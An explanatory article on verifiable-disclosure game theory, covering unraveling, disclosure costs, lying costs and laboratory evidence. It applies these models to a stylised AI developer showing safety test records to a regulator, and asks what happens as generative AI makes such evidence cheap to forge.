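# Verifiable disclosure when evidence becomes cheap to forge

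## Senders, receivers and the cost of forging evidence

Verifiable disclosure, a topic in information economics, concerns when an interested party can convince someone else by showing evidence. A seller wants the buyer to purchase, an entrepreneur wants funding, and a lawyer wants a ruling for the client. Each wants that outcome whatever the facts are, so their word alone counts for little, and they turn to documents, demonstrations and records. In their survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) trace the field's models to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other by Paul Milgrom. In those models, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

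Generative AI weakens that assumption because it can produce a convincing bank statement or photograph at very little cost. The assumption also matters for what AI developers publish about their own products. A system card accompanies an AI model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. An evaluation report gives the methods and results of particular tests, run by the developer or an outside group. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Readers of these documents mostly have to take the underlying results on trust.

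### A developer, a regulator and a test record

Economists model these situations as a game between a sender, who has private information and wants a favourable decision, and a receiver, who makes the decision. The sender's type is the private information that the receiver would like to know.

Suppose a developer wants a regulator to approve a new AI model. Half of all models are safe, and only the developer knows whether its own is. Approval is worth 1 to the developer whether or not the model is safe. The regulator gains 1 by approving a safe model, loses 4 by approving an unsafe one and gets 0 by refusing. A developer with a safe model can show a genuine test record at no cost. A developer with an unsafe model has no such record but can forge one at a cost of k.

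| | Regulator approves | Regulator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model, genuine record | developer 1, regulator 1 | developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Unsafe model, forged record | developer 1 − k, regulator −4 | developer −k, regulator 0 |
| Unsafe model, no record | developer 1, regulator −4 | developer 0, regulator 0 |

These payoffs determine how sure the regulator must be that a model is safe before approving it. If it puts the probability of safety at p, its expected payoff from approval is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is zero at p = 0.8, so the regulator approves only if p is at least 0.8. Half of all models are safe, so without further evidence p is 0.5, the expected payoff is −1.5, and the regulator approves no model.

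The game closely resembles one in Ben-Porath and colleagues, where an employer decides whether to hire at a fixed wage and every applicant wants the job. Their applicants cannot forge evidence. The example is also much simpler than reality, where safety comes in degrees and a developer may be unsure of its own type.

The regulator's starting probability of 0.5 is its prior belief. The probability it holds after seeing the developer's evidence is its posterior belief, and Bayes' rule connects the two. In the two-hypothesis form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the rule reads:

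P(safe | record) = P(safe) × P(record | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(record | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(record | unsafe)]

Suppose that every developer with a safe model shows a record and that half of those with unsafe models forge one. When the regulator sees a record, its probability that the model is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. The regulator still refuses because this is below the 0.8 needed for approval.

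In terms of odds, the same rule is that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The regulator starts at odds of 1 to 1 and needs 4 to 1, so a safe developer must be at least four times as likely as an unsafe one to have the record. The record's length and polish matter only so far as they make it harder for an unsafe developer to have one.

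How many unsafe developers forge evidence depends on whether forging benefits them, which depends on how the regulator treats records, which in turn depends on how many developers forge. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one in which the sender does as well as it can given how the receiver responds, the receiver does as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The regulator may still approve an unsafe model, but it is not systematically fooled, because it knows how often that happens.

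Bayes' rule does not apply to a message that no type of sender ever sends, because that message has probability zero. The rule therefore does not determine what the receiver would believe on seeing it, and different beliefs can support different equilibria of the same game. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, shows this with workers who use education to signal ability. All of them may acquire the same amount of education if employers would take any other amount as a sign of the lowest ability.

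That outcome is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike and the receiver learns nothing from their actions. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the receiver can tell them apart. In intermediate cases, some senders of one type imitate the other, and the receiver learns something but not everything.

### From cheap talk to hard evidence

At k = 0 the developer's record is cheap talk, a message that is equally easy to send whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform when the sender and receiver share some interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect report a range that contains the truth. For example, an adviser who wants a client to invest a little too much does not want the client to invest everything, so the adviser has reason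 to convey some information. The approval game lacks this shared interest because safe and unsafe developers want approval equally. An unsafe developer would therefore send any message that won approval for a safe one.

When k is unlimited, the record is hard evidence, a message that a sender can send only if what it shows is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a pianist. Playing a classical sonata proves that she can play, but banging on the keys doesn't prove that she can't, since a good pianist can do that too. So it may be possible to prove a claim but not its opposite. When evidence is perfectly hard, the receiver can learn something even from silence, because a sender with good news would have shown it. Economists call this argument unraveling.

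Their other illustration is a house deed, which they note proves that the person named on it either has owned the house or has obtained a forgery. Most documents, like the deed, are not strictly hard evidence, but they are treated as such for as long as forging them is more trouble than it is worth.

Sobel's formal description of a disclosure game makes this explicit. He lets the sender make any claim, but a false claim reduces the sender's payoff by an amount K, which he sets so high that nobody would choose to lie. On this account, how hard evidence is depends on the size of K. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. He places most real communication between them, where people can misrepresent what they know but lose some payoff by doing so.

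### What goes into the forging cost

Kartik lists several sources of such costs. A manager who cooks the books has to spend time and resources on it. A taxpayer who misreports income runs the risk of a random audit and a penalty. Experiments also suggest that many people simply dislike lying. Leaving that aversion aside, the forging cost has two parts:

k = c + dF

Here c is the production cost, the amount the sender spends making the false evidence. d is the chance that someone detects the forgery, and F is the resulting loss from fines, damages, lost business and the withdrawn approval. The product dF is the expected penalty. All amounts are relative to the gain from being believed, so k = 1 means a forgery costs exactly as much as approval is worth.

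The diploma on a doctor's wall, an example from Sobel's survey of signaling, shows why the split matters. A fake diploma was never very hard to make, but a patient can reasonably assume that the diploma is genuine because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. In other cases c was the main deterrent. Faking a video of an event, for example, once took actors, equipment and skill.

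In an invented example, forging a test record takes work worth c = 0.4, and the forger has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, which would bring a loss of F = 5. Then k = 0.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. If software cuts c to 0.02, k falls to 0.52. If the better forgeries also halve the chance of exposure, k falls to 0.27. F stays at 5 because it is the loss that courts, regulators and customers impose on an exposed forger. As c approaches zero, k approaches the expected penalty.

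The fall in c is the easier part to document. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes how work that once needed video editors, designers or voice actors now needs a prompt or a template, and how a forger can keep trying until the result looks right. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI coding agents with a PDF editing tool turned 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms into 134 forged ones for three fictitious loan applicants. The agents left the issuers' fonts, layouts and amounts unchanged.

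Ren and colleagues then gave each applicant's file to a different reviewer with experience in underwriting or loan processing, without mentioning any forgery. In 14 of the 132 judgements, reviewers identified a real trace of the editing, always a mismatched account or taxpayer number that the researchers had noticed and knowingly left in. Reviewers also complained about how some pages looked, but the genuine originals had the same features. In the 31 files without a mismatch, reviewers found no trace of the editing. The study is very small, with three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, and it comes from a vendor, Scam.ai. It is a poor measure of how well the profession detects fraud, but it does show that a forged document can have no visible flaws for a careful reader to find.

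Larger studies of images have had similar results. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people real and generated photographs of the sort that turn up in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Participants judged 64.8% correctly overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models given the same task never labelled a real photograph as fake, but caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review covering text, images and voices, also found that people generally don't beat chance reliably.

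Purpose-built detectors do better, though they are less accurate on documents than on ordinary pictures. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tuned six of them to pass 95% of genuine images. The best caught 73% of generated natural photographs and 59% of generated documents. Training on documents narrowed the gap somewhat, so d can also rise.

All of these experiments measure detection by looking, and none used the test records of an AI model. A lender who telephones the bank that supposedly issued a statement can detect a forgery even if it looks convincing. The detection chance therefore depends on the receiver's habits as well as the forger's tools, and technology lowers it most where receivers rely on appearance. F does not depend on the receiver's habits or the forger's tools. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected AI-generated video of a supposed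 witness and sanctioned its submission; a court can impose the same sanction however little the video cost to make.

### Lying, deceiving and withholding

Forgery is one of several ways to mislead, and Sobel's definitions distinguish them. Each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the truth is one of these possibilities". Whether a message is a lie depends only on that meaning and the sender's belief. It is a lie if the sender believes that the truth is not among the possibilities. The message is true if the truth is among them, and it is the whole truth if the truth is the only possibility included.

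A message deceives if another message available to the sender would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. In the earlier case, where half of the unsafe developers forge, a forged record raises the regulator's belief in safety to 0.67. The regulator would have known the model was unsafe if the developer had shown nothing, so the forger has both lied and deceived. If the regulator instead ignores all records and keeps its belief at 0.5, the forged record is still a lie but deceives nobody. The safe developer is the one harmed in that case, because its genuine record can no longer persuade the regulator.

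Lies that everyone discounts are common, and Sobel gives the examples of sellers' inflated claims and overgenerous letters of recommendation. People also commonly deceive without lying, usually by telling only part of the truth. For example, a developer might run ten safety tests and publish only the seven its model passed. The published results are all genuine, but by Sobel's definition the developer is being deceptive if it could have published all ten and readers would then have judged the model more accurately. Making evidence more difficult to forge would not deter this, because the developer has forged nothing.

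Two features of these definitions matter for enforcement. Sobel notes that the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines also treat omissions as potentially deceptive but, unlike his definition, require a material effect on the consumer. He uses a separate term, damage, for a message that leads the receiver to a worse decision. The second feature is that a lie depends on what the sender believes, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly thinks its model is safe is not lying when it says so. Sobel acknowledges that a law against false statements might need an objective standard of truth instead.

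## Why silence reveals bad news when evidence cannot be forged

In the approval game, if forging is impossible, every developer with a safe model shows its record, so the regulator can conclude that a silent developer's model is unsafe. The regulator then approves every safe model and no unsafe ones, and its average payoff rises from 0 to 0.5.

With only two types of sender, it is nearly obvious that silence reveals bad news. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that it also does so when quality comes in many degrees, even though a mediocre sender might hope to pass for average by saying nothing.

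### How unraveling works

A seller has a product whose quality, x, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The seller knows x and can prove it at no cost. Buyers compete for the product, so its price equals the quality they expect.

If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would expect an average quality of 0.5 and pay 0.5. A seller with quality 0.9 could get 0.9 by proving it, and every other seller above 0.5 would also gain from disclosing. Only sellers below 0.5 would then stay silent, and their average quality is 0.25, so the price of an undisclosed product falls to 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing, which lowers that price to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero.

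If all sellers below some level t stayed silent, buyers would pay t/2 for an undisclosed product, and a seller just below t could get almost t by disclosing. This holds for any t above the lowest quality, so in equilibrium every seller except the very worst discloses. Buyers who follow this reasoning can treat silence as a sign of the worst quality from the start, without waiting for the rounds to play out.

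The original models also allow vague claims, as long as they are true. A seller with quality 0.9 may say "at least 0.6", but would rather not get the same price as a seller at 0.6. Buyers therefore assume the lowest quality consistent with the claim, which economists call a sceptical reading. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less to own than some of its competitors. A sceptical customer would assume that the competitors missing from the chart are cheaper.

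The argument assumes that disclosure is free, the receiver knows that the sender holds evidence, the receiver is sceptical, every sender gains from looking better, and nobody can forge evidence. Any of the first four assumptions can fail even when evidence cannot be forged.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. This cost may be the price of verifying the information or the harm done when competitors or regulators read it.

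Suppose that disclosure costs a seller 0.1, so that a seller with quality x ends up with x − 0.1 by disclosing. If all sellers below t stay silent, buyers pay t/2 for an undisclosed product. The seller exactly at t is equally well off either way:

t − 0.1 = t/2, so t = 0.2

The lowest 20% of sellers stay silent and receive 0.1, which is their average quality. Buyers still treat silence as bad news, but not as the worst possible news. In general, the quality threshold for disclosing is twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 nobody discloses.

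Sellers would be better off on average if disclosure were impossible. The average price is 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, but 80% of sellers spend 0.1 on disclosure so that buyers don't mistake them for the rest.

In the approval game, a moderate disclosure cost changes much less. Approval is worth 1, so if the cost is below 1, every developer with a safe model will show its record, and every silent developer still has an unsafe model. Costs create silence mainly where better evidence improves the result only slightly.

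A fixed cost that everyone knows is a strong assumption, since outsiders rarely know what a disclosure would cost a particular firm. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) lets the cost vary from sender to sender and keeps it private. A sender discloses if its quality minus its own cost is at least P, the price a silent sender receives, and P must equal the average quality of silent senders.

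The effect shows up in the uniform example if half of the sellers face no cost and the other half face a cost of 0.2. The average cost is still 0.1. Sellers with no cost stay silent below P, and the others stay silent below P + 0.2. Their combined average quality must equal P:

[P²/2 + (P + 0.2)²/2] ÷ [P + (P + 0.2)] = P

This simplifies to P² = 0.02, so P is about 0.14. Of the sellers with no cost, 14% stay silent, compared with 34% of the others, so 24% stay silent overall instead of 20%. Silence is now weaker evidence of a bad product because a silent seller may have a high cost and a decent product. Bertomeu and colleagues prove more generally that when costs are low or quality is very uncertain, more uncertainty about costs leads to less disclosure.

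They also show that a disclosure cost need not produce any silence, contrary to a common belief. The seller at the threshold is indifferent only if the average quality below it is lower than the seller's own by exactly the cost of disclosure. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, this gap may exceed the cost at every possible threshold. Then the best seller in any silent group would gain by disclosing, so everyone discloses despite the cost.

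Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated a high average disclosure cost that varied considerably between firms. The forecasts included many negative surprises, which older models without random costs would rule out. The estimate depends on the model because nobody observes these costs directly, but the negative forecasts are hard to reconcile with a single cost for every firm.

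### When the sender may have nothing to show

A sender who says nothing may have no evidence. People usually can't prove that they don't have something, so in Ronald Dye's 1985 model, a sender with unfavorable evidence can stay silent and appear to have none.

Suppose that half of all sellers hold evidence of their quality and half hold none. Sellers without evidence have to be silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Holders below some threshold t choose to be silent, and their average is t/2. For every seller without evidence there are t silent holders, so the average quality of all silent sellers is

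(0.5 + t × t/2) ÷ (1 + t)

A holder at the threshold gets t by disclosing, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Holders below 0.41 stay silent and get 0.41, more than their products are worth. Sellers without evidence also get 0.41, less than their products' average value of 0.5, because buyers suspect them of hiding something, as about 29% of silent sellers are.

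Some holders of unfavorable evidence can stay silent even when few sellers lack evidence. If q is the share of sellers without evidence, the same steps give t = √q ÷ (1 + √q), and holders below t stay silent. When one seller in ten lacks evidence, t is 0.24. When one in a hundred does, the lowest 9% of holders still stay silent.

Costs and missing evidence also reinforce each other. If half the sellers lack evidence and disclosure costs 0.1, Bertomeu and colleagues' equation for the combined case gives a threshold of about 0.52.

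In the approval game, missing evidence hurts only developers with safe models. Suppose that half of these developers never ran the test. Among silent developers, the chance that a model is safe is then 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one in three. The regulator needs a chance of 0.8, so it refuses all of them. It approves no unsafe models, but it also refuses half of the safe ones.

These examples suggest that a receiver should be more suspicious of silence when it believes that the sender probably has evidence. That belief is harder to define when there are several kinds of evidence. A prosecutor may have DNA results, witnesses, both or neither. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) orders senders according to who can imitate whom by withholding evidence. A prosecutor with DNA results can pass for one without them, but not the reverse. One receiver expects more evidence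 than another if, in every such pair, it assigns a higher relative probability to the sender who could be withholding something.

Rappoport proves that a receiver who expects more evidence in this sense responds less favourably to every message, whatever the receiver's preferences. Conversely, if one belief makes receivers with any preferences respond less favourably than another belief does, it is a belief in more evidence. The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Rappoport points to a possible real example in the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

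Senders therefore benefit from seeming to have little evidence. A regulator could remove this benefit by requiring every developer to run a standard test, even if publishing the result were optional. No developer could then plausibly claim to have no result, so silence would be a stronger sign of bad news.

### Whether receivers are sceptical enough

Unraveling depends on buyers understanding what silence implies. Suppose that a fifth of buyers are naive and pay 0.5 for any undisclosed product, and that sellers can't tell which buyers these are. If sellers with quality below t stay silent, the other buyers pay t/2 for an undisclosed product, so a silent seller expects a price of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × t/2. A seller at the threshold would get t by disclosing, and setting the two prices equal gives t = 1/6. Sellers below that threshold do better by staying silent, and naive buyers pay 0.5 for products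 whose average quality is about 0.08.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game in which an informed sender chose whether to reveal the facts to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Their decisions closely followed their stated beliefs about how receivers would respond, and those beliefs were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, as senders who stayed silent had often expected.

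The result changes when players get repeated feedback. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment by Jin and colleagues, players who learned the outcomes of their interactions eventually reached the predicted equilibrium.

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's own experiment shows more precisely where the reasoning fails. They ran 21 sessions with 354 people, mostly science students at French engineering schools, who played 3,690 games in total. The sender saw two cards, each yellow or blue, and could show both, one or neither. The three possible combinations were equally likely. The receiver then chose one of three actions, each correct for one combination, and earned 3 points for a correct choice. The sender's payoffs differed between sessions. In some sessions, the sender wanted the receiver to believe the cards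 were a particular combination, whatever they actually were.

Receivers had no trouble with the evidence itself. When they saw at least one card, about 99% of their choices were consistent with it. Silence was harder, and the difficulty depended on how many types had something to hide:

| Games in which sceptical reading leads to full disclosure | Sceptical choices after silence | Correct choices after silence |
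|---|---|---|
| One type has a reason to hide | 98% | 94% |
| Two types have a reason to hide | 68% | 50% |

Guessing at random among the three combinations would be correct 33% of the time. In the games with two types who had a reason to hide, receivers would reach the 50% rate by ruling out the third type and guessing between the other two. Most people could work out that a silent sender was hiding something, but fewer reasoned that the better of the two hidden types would have come forward. Accordingly, senders with something to hide showed both cards only 5% of the time.

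The approval game requires only the first of these steps, so the 98% figure is more relevant to it. With many degrees of quality, full unraveling requires buyers to repeat the reasoning many times, and the 68% figure suggests they would stop early.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, also finds that receivers are too trusting. Senders saw noisy signals about an unknown state and could disclose at most one or at most three of them, depending on the treatment. In some treatments they held more signals than they could show, so they could also choose which ones to show. In the others they could show every signal, but they often concealed the unfavourable ones. Receivers' guesses about the state were too high on average in all six treatments.

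Studies outside the laboratory found the same pattern. Farina and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards in which sellers concealed more than the theory predicts. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet cite a study in which audiences failed to infer how poor, on average, films were when studios kept them from critics before release. Professional regulators may well be more sceptical than students or cinema audiences, but they seldom find out what a silent firm was hiding, so they may lack the feedback that taught players in the laboratory.

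Simulations by Farina and colleagues suggest that compulsory disclosure, an obvious remedy for trusting receivers, can have mixed effects even where concealment is the only problem. A minority of their senders were "deception averse", meaning that when the true state was low, they withheld a high signal that would have misled the receiver. Their silence was informative, and a mandate would have forced them to show misleading evidence instead.

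### When looking better brings no further gain

The seller in the uniform example always earns more by seeming better, but some senders don't. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves that it is worth exactly 0.9 to her, the monopolist charges 0.9 and she gains nothing.

If buyers' values for a product are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a monopolist who knows nothing more charges 0.5. Buyers with values below 0.5 can prove this without revealing their exact value, and the monopolist's best price for them is 0.25. The others stay silent and pay 0.5. No buyer wants to reveal more, so this partial disclosure is stable. Ali and colleagues show that such settings have equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none.

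In approval decisions, once the regulator is willing to approve, a developer gains nothing from making it more confident that the model is safe. Suppose that 90% of models were safe instead of half. The regulator's expected payoff from approving without evidence would be 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5, so it would approve every silent developer. Safe developers would then have no reason to show their records. Everyone could stay silent, and the regulator would average 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it would get if safe developers showed them.

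Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study this problem for any receiver with a limited number of actions. When the receiver responds to each quality level with one definite action, the outcome is an equilibrium if every sender does at least as well as it would by revealing everything, and each action is the receiver's best choice given the group of senders who get it.

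Both conditions can hold with very little disclosure. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a regulator approves a product if its expected quality is at least 0.6. All developers above 0.2 can make the same true statement, "quality is at least 0.2". Their average quality is 0.6, so the regulator approves. A developer at 0.9 could prove more but already has approval, and developers below 0.2 can't make the statement. Half of the approved products fall below the regulator's standard, and on average the regulator gains no more than if it had refused everyone. The developers do as well as if they had committed to the best possible disclosure policy before learning their quality. Titova and Zhang establish when senders can achieve this.

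So a regulator with a yes-or-no decision can't count on competition to make developers disclose detailed evidence. It can ask for the detail and refuse anyone who gives less. That would split the group in this example, because developers below 0.6 could not prove that they met the standard.

A sceptical reading of silence can also be implausible. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist politician who knows whether conditions favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. He would lose the election by revealing either fact, so he prefers to stay silent in both cases. The voter could still learn the truth by treating silence as a sign of left-wing conditions, for example, since the politician would then lose whether he spoke or not. But his incentives don't justify that reading. The paper's test allows groups of senders to announce credibly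 why they are staying silent, and it rules out this equilibrium.

People in the laboratory didn't interpret silence this way either. In one of Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's games, senders with two yellow cards wanted to pass for senders with two blue ones, and vice versa. Only senders with one card of each color had no reason to stay silent. Full disclosure would require receivers to attribute silence to that type, but they did so only 8% of the time.

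### When a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance

Under certain conditions, a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to a harsh policy towards silence. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove this in *Evidence Games*, using a model in which an informed agent chooses which verifiable evidence to show to a principal, who sets a reward. The agent wants the highest possible reward whatever the evidence. Under those conditions, the outcome is the same whether the principal sets the reward after seeing the evidence or commits to a reward policy beforehand.

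The first condition is that an agent can always show everything it has, and can pass for another agent only by leaving something out. The second is that the best reward for a mixed group lies between the best rewards for its members. The third, truth-leaning, selects among equilibria. It requires that agents tell the whole truth when nothing else would earn them more, and that the principal take an unexpected message at face value. Truth-leaning would break up the group of developers with quality above 0.2, because those above 0.6 would reveal their quality and leave the others with an average of 0.4.

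The seller who holds evidence half the time illustrates the result. Let the receiver's loss be the squared difference between the price it sets and the true quality, and suppose it commits to a price a for silent sellers. Holders below a stay silent, and the average loss is

½ × [1/12 + (½ − a)²] + ½ × a³/3

The first part of the loss comes from sellers without evidence, where 1/12 is the variance of their quality. The second comes from the silent holders. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives a² + 2a − 1 = 0, the same equation that produced the threshold of 0.41 without commitment. A receiver that committed to pay nothing for silence would make every holder disclose, but it would badly underpay sellers who had nothing to show, raising its average loss from 0.057 to 0.167.

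The proof assumes that nobody can forge evidence. If senders can forge it at a cost, commitment can matter. In the approval game with k = 0.5, a regulator could make forging unprofitable by committing to approve slightly fewer than half of all records, chosen at random. Without that commitment, the regulator would want to approve every record once developers stopped forging, which would make forging profitable again.

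## What happens to honest evidence as forging gets cheaper

In the approval game, approval is worth 1 to an unsafe developer, and forging costs k. If k is above 1, forging loses money even when it is certain to work, so nobody forges. Every record is then genuine, and the regulator does as well as it would if evidence were impossible to forge.

If k is below 1, then in equilibrium some but not all unsafe developers forge, and the regulator approves some but not all of the records. If no unsafe developer forged, the regulator would approve every record, and an unsafe developer could gain 1 − k by forging. If all of them forged, a record would leave the regulator's belief at 0.5, so the regulator would refuse everyone and each forger would lose k.

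The regulator will approve some records and refuse others only if it is indifferent, which requires a belief of exactly 0.8. If a share f of unsafe developers forge, then

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5f) = 0.8, so f = 0.25

Unsafe developers will split between forging and staying silent only if forging gains them nothing on average. If the regulator approves a record with probability a, the expected gain from forging is a − k, so a must equal k.

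| Forging cost k | Unsafe developers who forge | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 0 |
| 0.52 | 25% | 52% | 13% | 0 |
| 0.27 | 25% | 27% | about 7% | 0 |

The three lower values of k come from the earlier example in which software made a test record cheaper to forge and the forgery harder to detect. Forgery does not become more common as k falls from 0.9 to 0.27, because the regulator approves fewer records, which removes the extra profit from forging. As a result, honest developers' chance of approval falls from 90% to 27%. If the production cost fell to zero, k would equal the expected penalty of 0.25, and a quarter of safe models would be approved.

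The regulator's own loss comes all at once, when k drops below 1. From then on, it approves one unsafe model for every four safe ones. It loses 4 on the unsafe model and gains 1 on each safe one, so it would do equally well by ignoring records.

The approval probability can describe real regulators, who don't decide by lottery, if some examiners are slightly stricter than others and a developer doesn't know which one it will get. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small private differences between decision-makers can make their choices look random to others, and *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) applies this idea to communication.

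### When most models are safe

Now suppose 90% of models are safe. Even if every unsafe developer forges, the regulator still believes a model with a record is safe with probability 0.9, which is enough for approval. So every unsafe developer forges as long as k is below 1, and the regulator approves everyone and learns nothing from the records. Its average payoff is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and 0.5 is also what it got when every developer stayed silent.

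Honest developers lose nothing in this case because they are all approved. The harm falls on the regulator and the people it protects, and it is harder to notice because no applicant has a reason to complain.

If the share of safe models is p and p is below 0.8, the share of unsafe developers who forge is p ÷ [4(1 − p)]. That share rises from 25% when half of all models are safe to 58% when 70% are safe, and reaches 100% when 80% are safe. A good reputation for the industry makes each unsafe developer more likely to forge, because the regulator can tolerate more forgeries before it stops trusting the records.

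### When lies come in degrees

Forgery in the approval game is all-or-nothing, but many false claims vary in how far they stretch the truth. In Kartik's model, a sender of type t, between 0 and 1, claims to be type m and incurs a lying cost of kC. C is smallest when the claim is true and rises more and more steeply as m moves away from t. Such a cost could arise if lies have a fixed chance of detection and penalties rise more than proportionally with the size of the lie.

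Kartik's worked example uses C = (m − t)², so k is the cost to the worst type of claiming to be the best. All types are equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a and wants it to match t, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias b. Their losses are (a − t)² and (a − t − b)².

Everyone telling the truth is not an equilibrium. If the receiver took claims at face value, a tiny exaggeration would raise the receiver's action at almost no cost to the sender, since the lying cost is flat close to the truth. All types except the lowest would therefore exaggerate, the receiver would learn to discount their claims, and anyone who then told the truth would look worse than they were. Senders end up exaggerating just to be seen as what they are, and they incur the lying cost even though the receiver isn't fooled.

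The amount of exaggeration follows from the condition that no sender should gain by copying the claim of a slightly better type. Let ρ(t) be the claim that type t makes. For each unit by which copying raises the receiver's belief, the sender gains 2b, the slope of its payoff when the action equals t. The claim must rise by ρ′(t) to achieve this, and each unit of extra claim costs 2k(ρ(t) − t). Setting gain equal to cost gives the differential equation

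ρ′(t) = b ÷ [k(ρ(t) − t)]

The lowest type has nobody below it to be confused with, so it tells the truth and ρ(0) = 0. For higher types, the exaggeration ρ(t) − t grows with t towards b/k. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, for example, a sender of type 0.3 claims to be about 0.67, and the receiver correctly infers that the sender's type is 0.3.

This cannot continue all the way up, because no claim can exceed 1. The solution reaches that limit at type

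1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

which is below 1 for any positive k. The types above it have no higher claims with which to distinguish themselves. Kartik proves that for this reason full separation is impossible at any lying cost, and he concentrates on equilibria in which low types reveal themselves and high types pool on the highest claim. Pooling in fact starts somewhat earlier than the formula suggests, at the type that is indifferent between revealing itself and joining the pool. For b = 0.5, his conditions give these results:

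| Lying cost k | Types that reveal themselves | Types that claim to be 1 | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | lowest 81% | top 19% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | lowest 39% | top 61% | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | lowest 16% | top 84% | 0.049 |
| 0.25 or less | none | all | 0.083 |

As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth and almost every type reveals itself. As k falls, pooling starts with the highest types and spreads to lower ones, so the best senders are the first who can no longer prove how good they are. With this bias, communication ends at k = 0.25, well before lying is free.

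Kartik also lets senders stay silent without any direct penalty, assuming that every sender wants to seem as good as possible. There is then an equilibrium in which the receiver treats silence as a sign of the worst type, as in the unraveling argument, so senders have no reason to stay silent. When k is close to zero, however, they all claim to be the best, so everyone still publishes something but the receiver learns nothing about quality.

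### When claims have no ceiling

Full separation is possible again if claims have no upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, use nearly the same model but let types, and therefore claims, be any number from 0 upwards. They prove that for any k > 0 there is an equilibrium in which every type reveals itself. The differential equation is the same as before, but its solution never reaches a maximum claim. High types exaggerate by almost b/k, and the receiver subtracts the exaggeration.

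A version of the approval game without a ceiling shows who pays for this. Suppose that a test produces a score, which is truly 1 for a safe model and 0 for an unsafe one, and that exaggerating a score by x costs kx². Faking a safe model's true score still costs k, but the regulator can ask for more than that. If it approves only scores of at least 1/√k, an unsafe developer would have to spend k × (1/√k)² = 1, all that approval is worth, so it has no reason to try. A safe developer starts from a score of 1 and can reach the bar for less:

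k × (1/√k − 1)² = (1 − √k)²

At k = 0.25, the bar is a score of 2, and a safe developer spends 0.25 to reach it. At k = 0.01, the bar is 10 and the developer spends 0.81. At k = 0.0001, the bar is 100 and the developer spends 0.98, which leaves it only 0.02 of the value of approval. The regulator still tells safe models from unsafe ones and still averages 0.5, but the safe developer spends nearly everything it gains on exaggeration that deceives no one.

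Honest senders lose almost all of their benefit whether or not there is a ceiling on what they can claim, but the ceiling determines whether the receiver still learns anything. Many safety results have a ceiling, such as a pass mark or a score of 100%. A scale that extends somewhat above the best honest result helps only for a while, because the exaggeration needed keeps growing as lying gets easier. In the model with types between 0 and 1 and b = 0.5, the best type would have to claim to be about 10.4 at k = 0.01.

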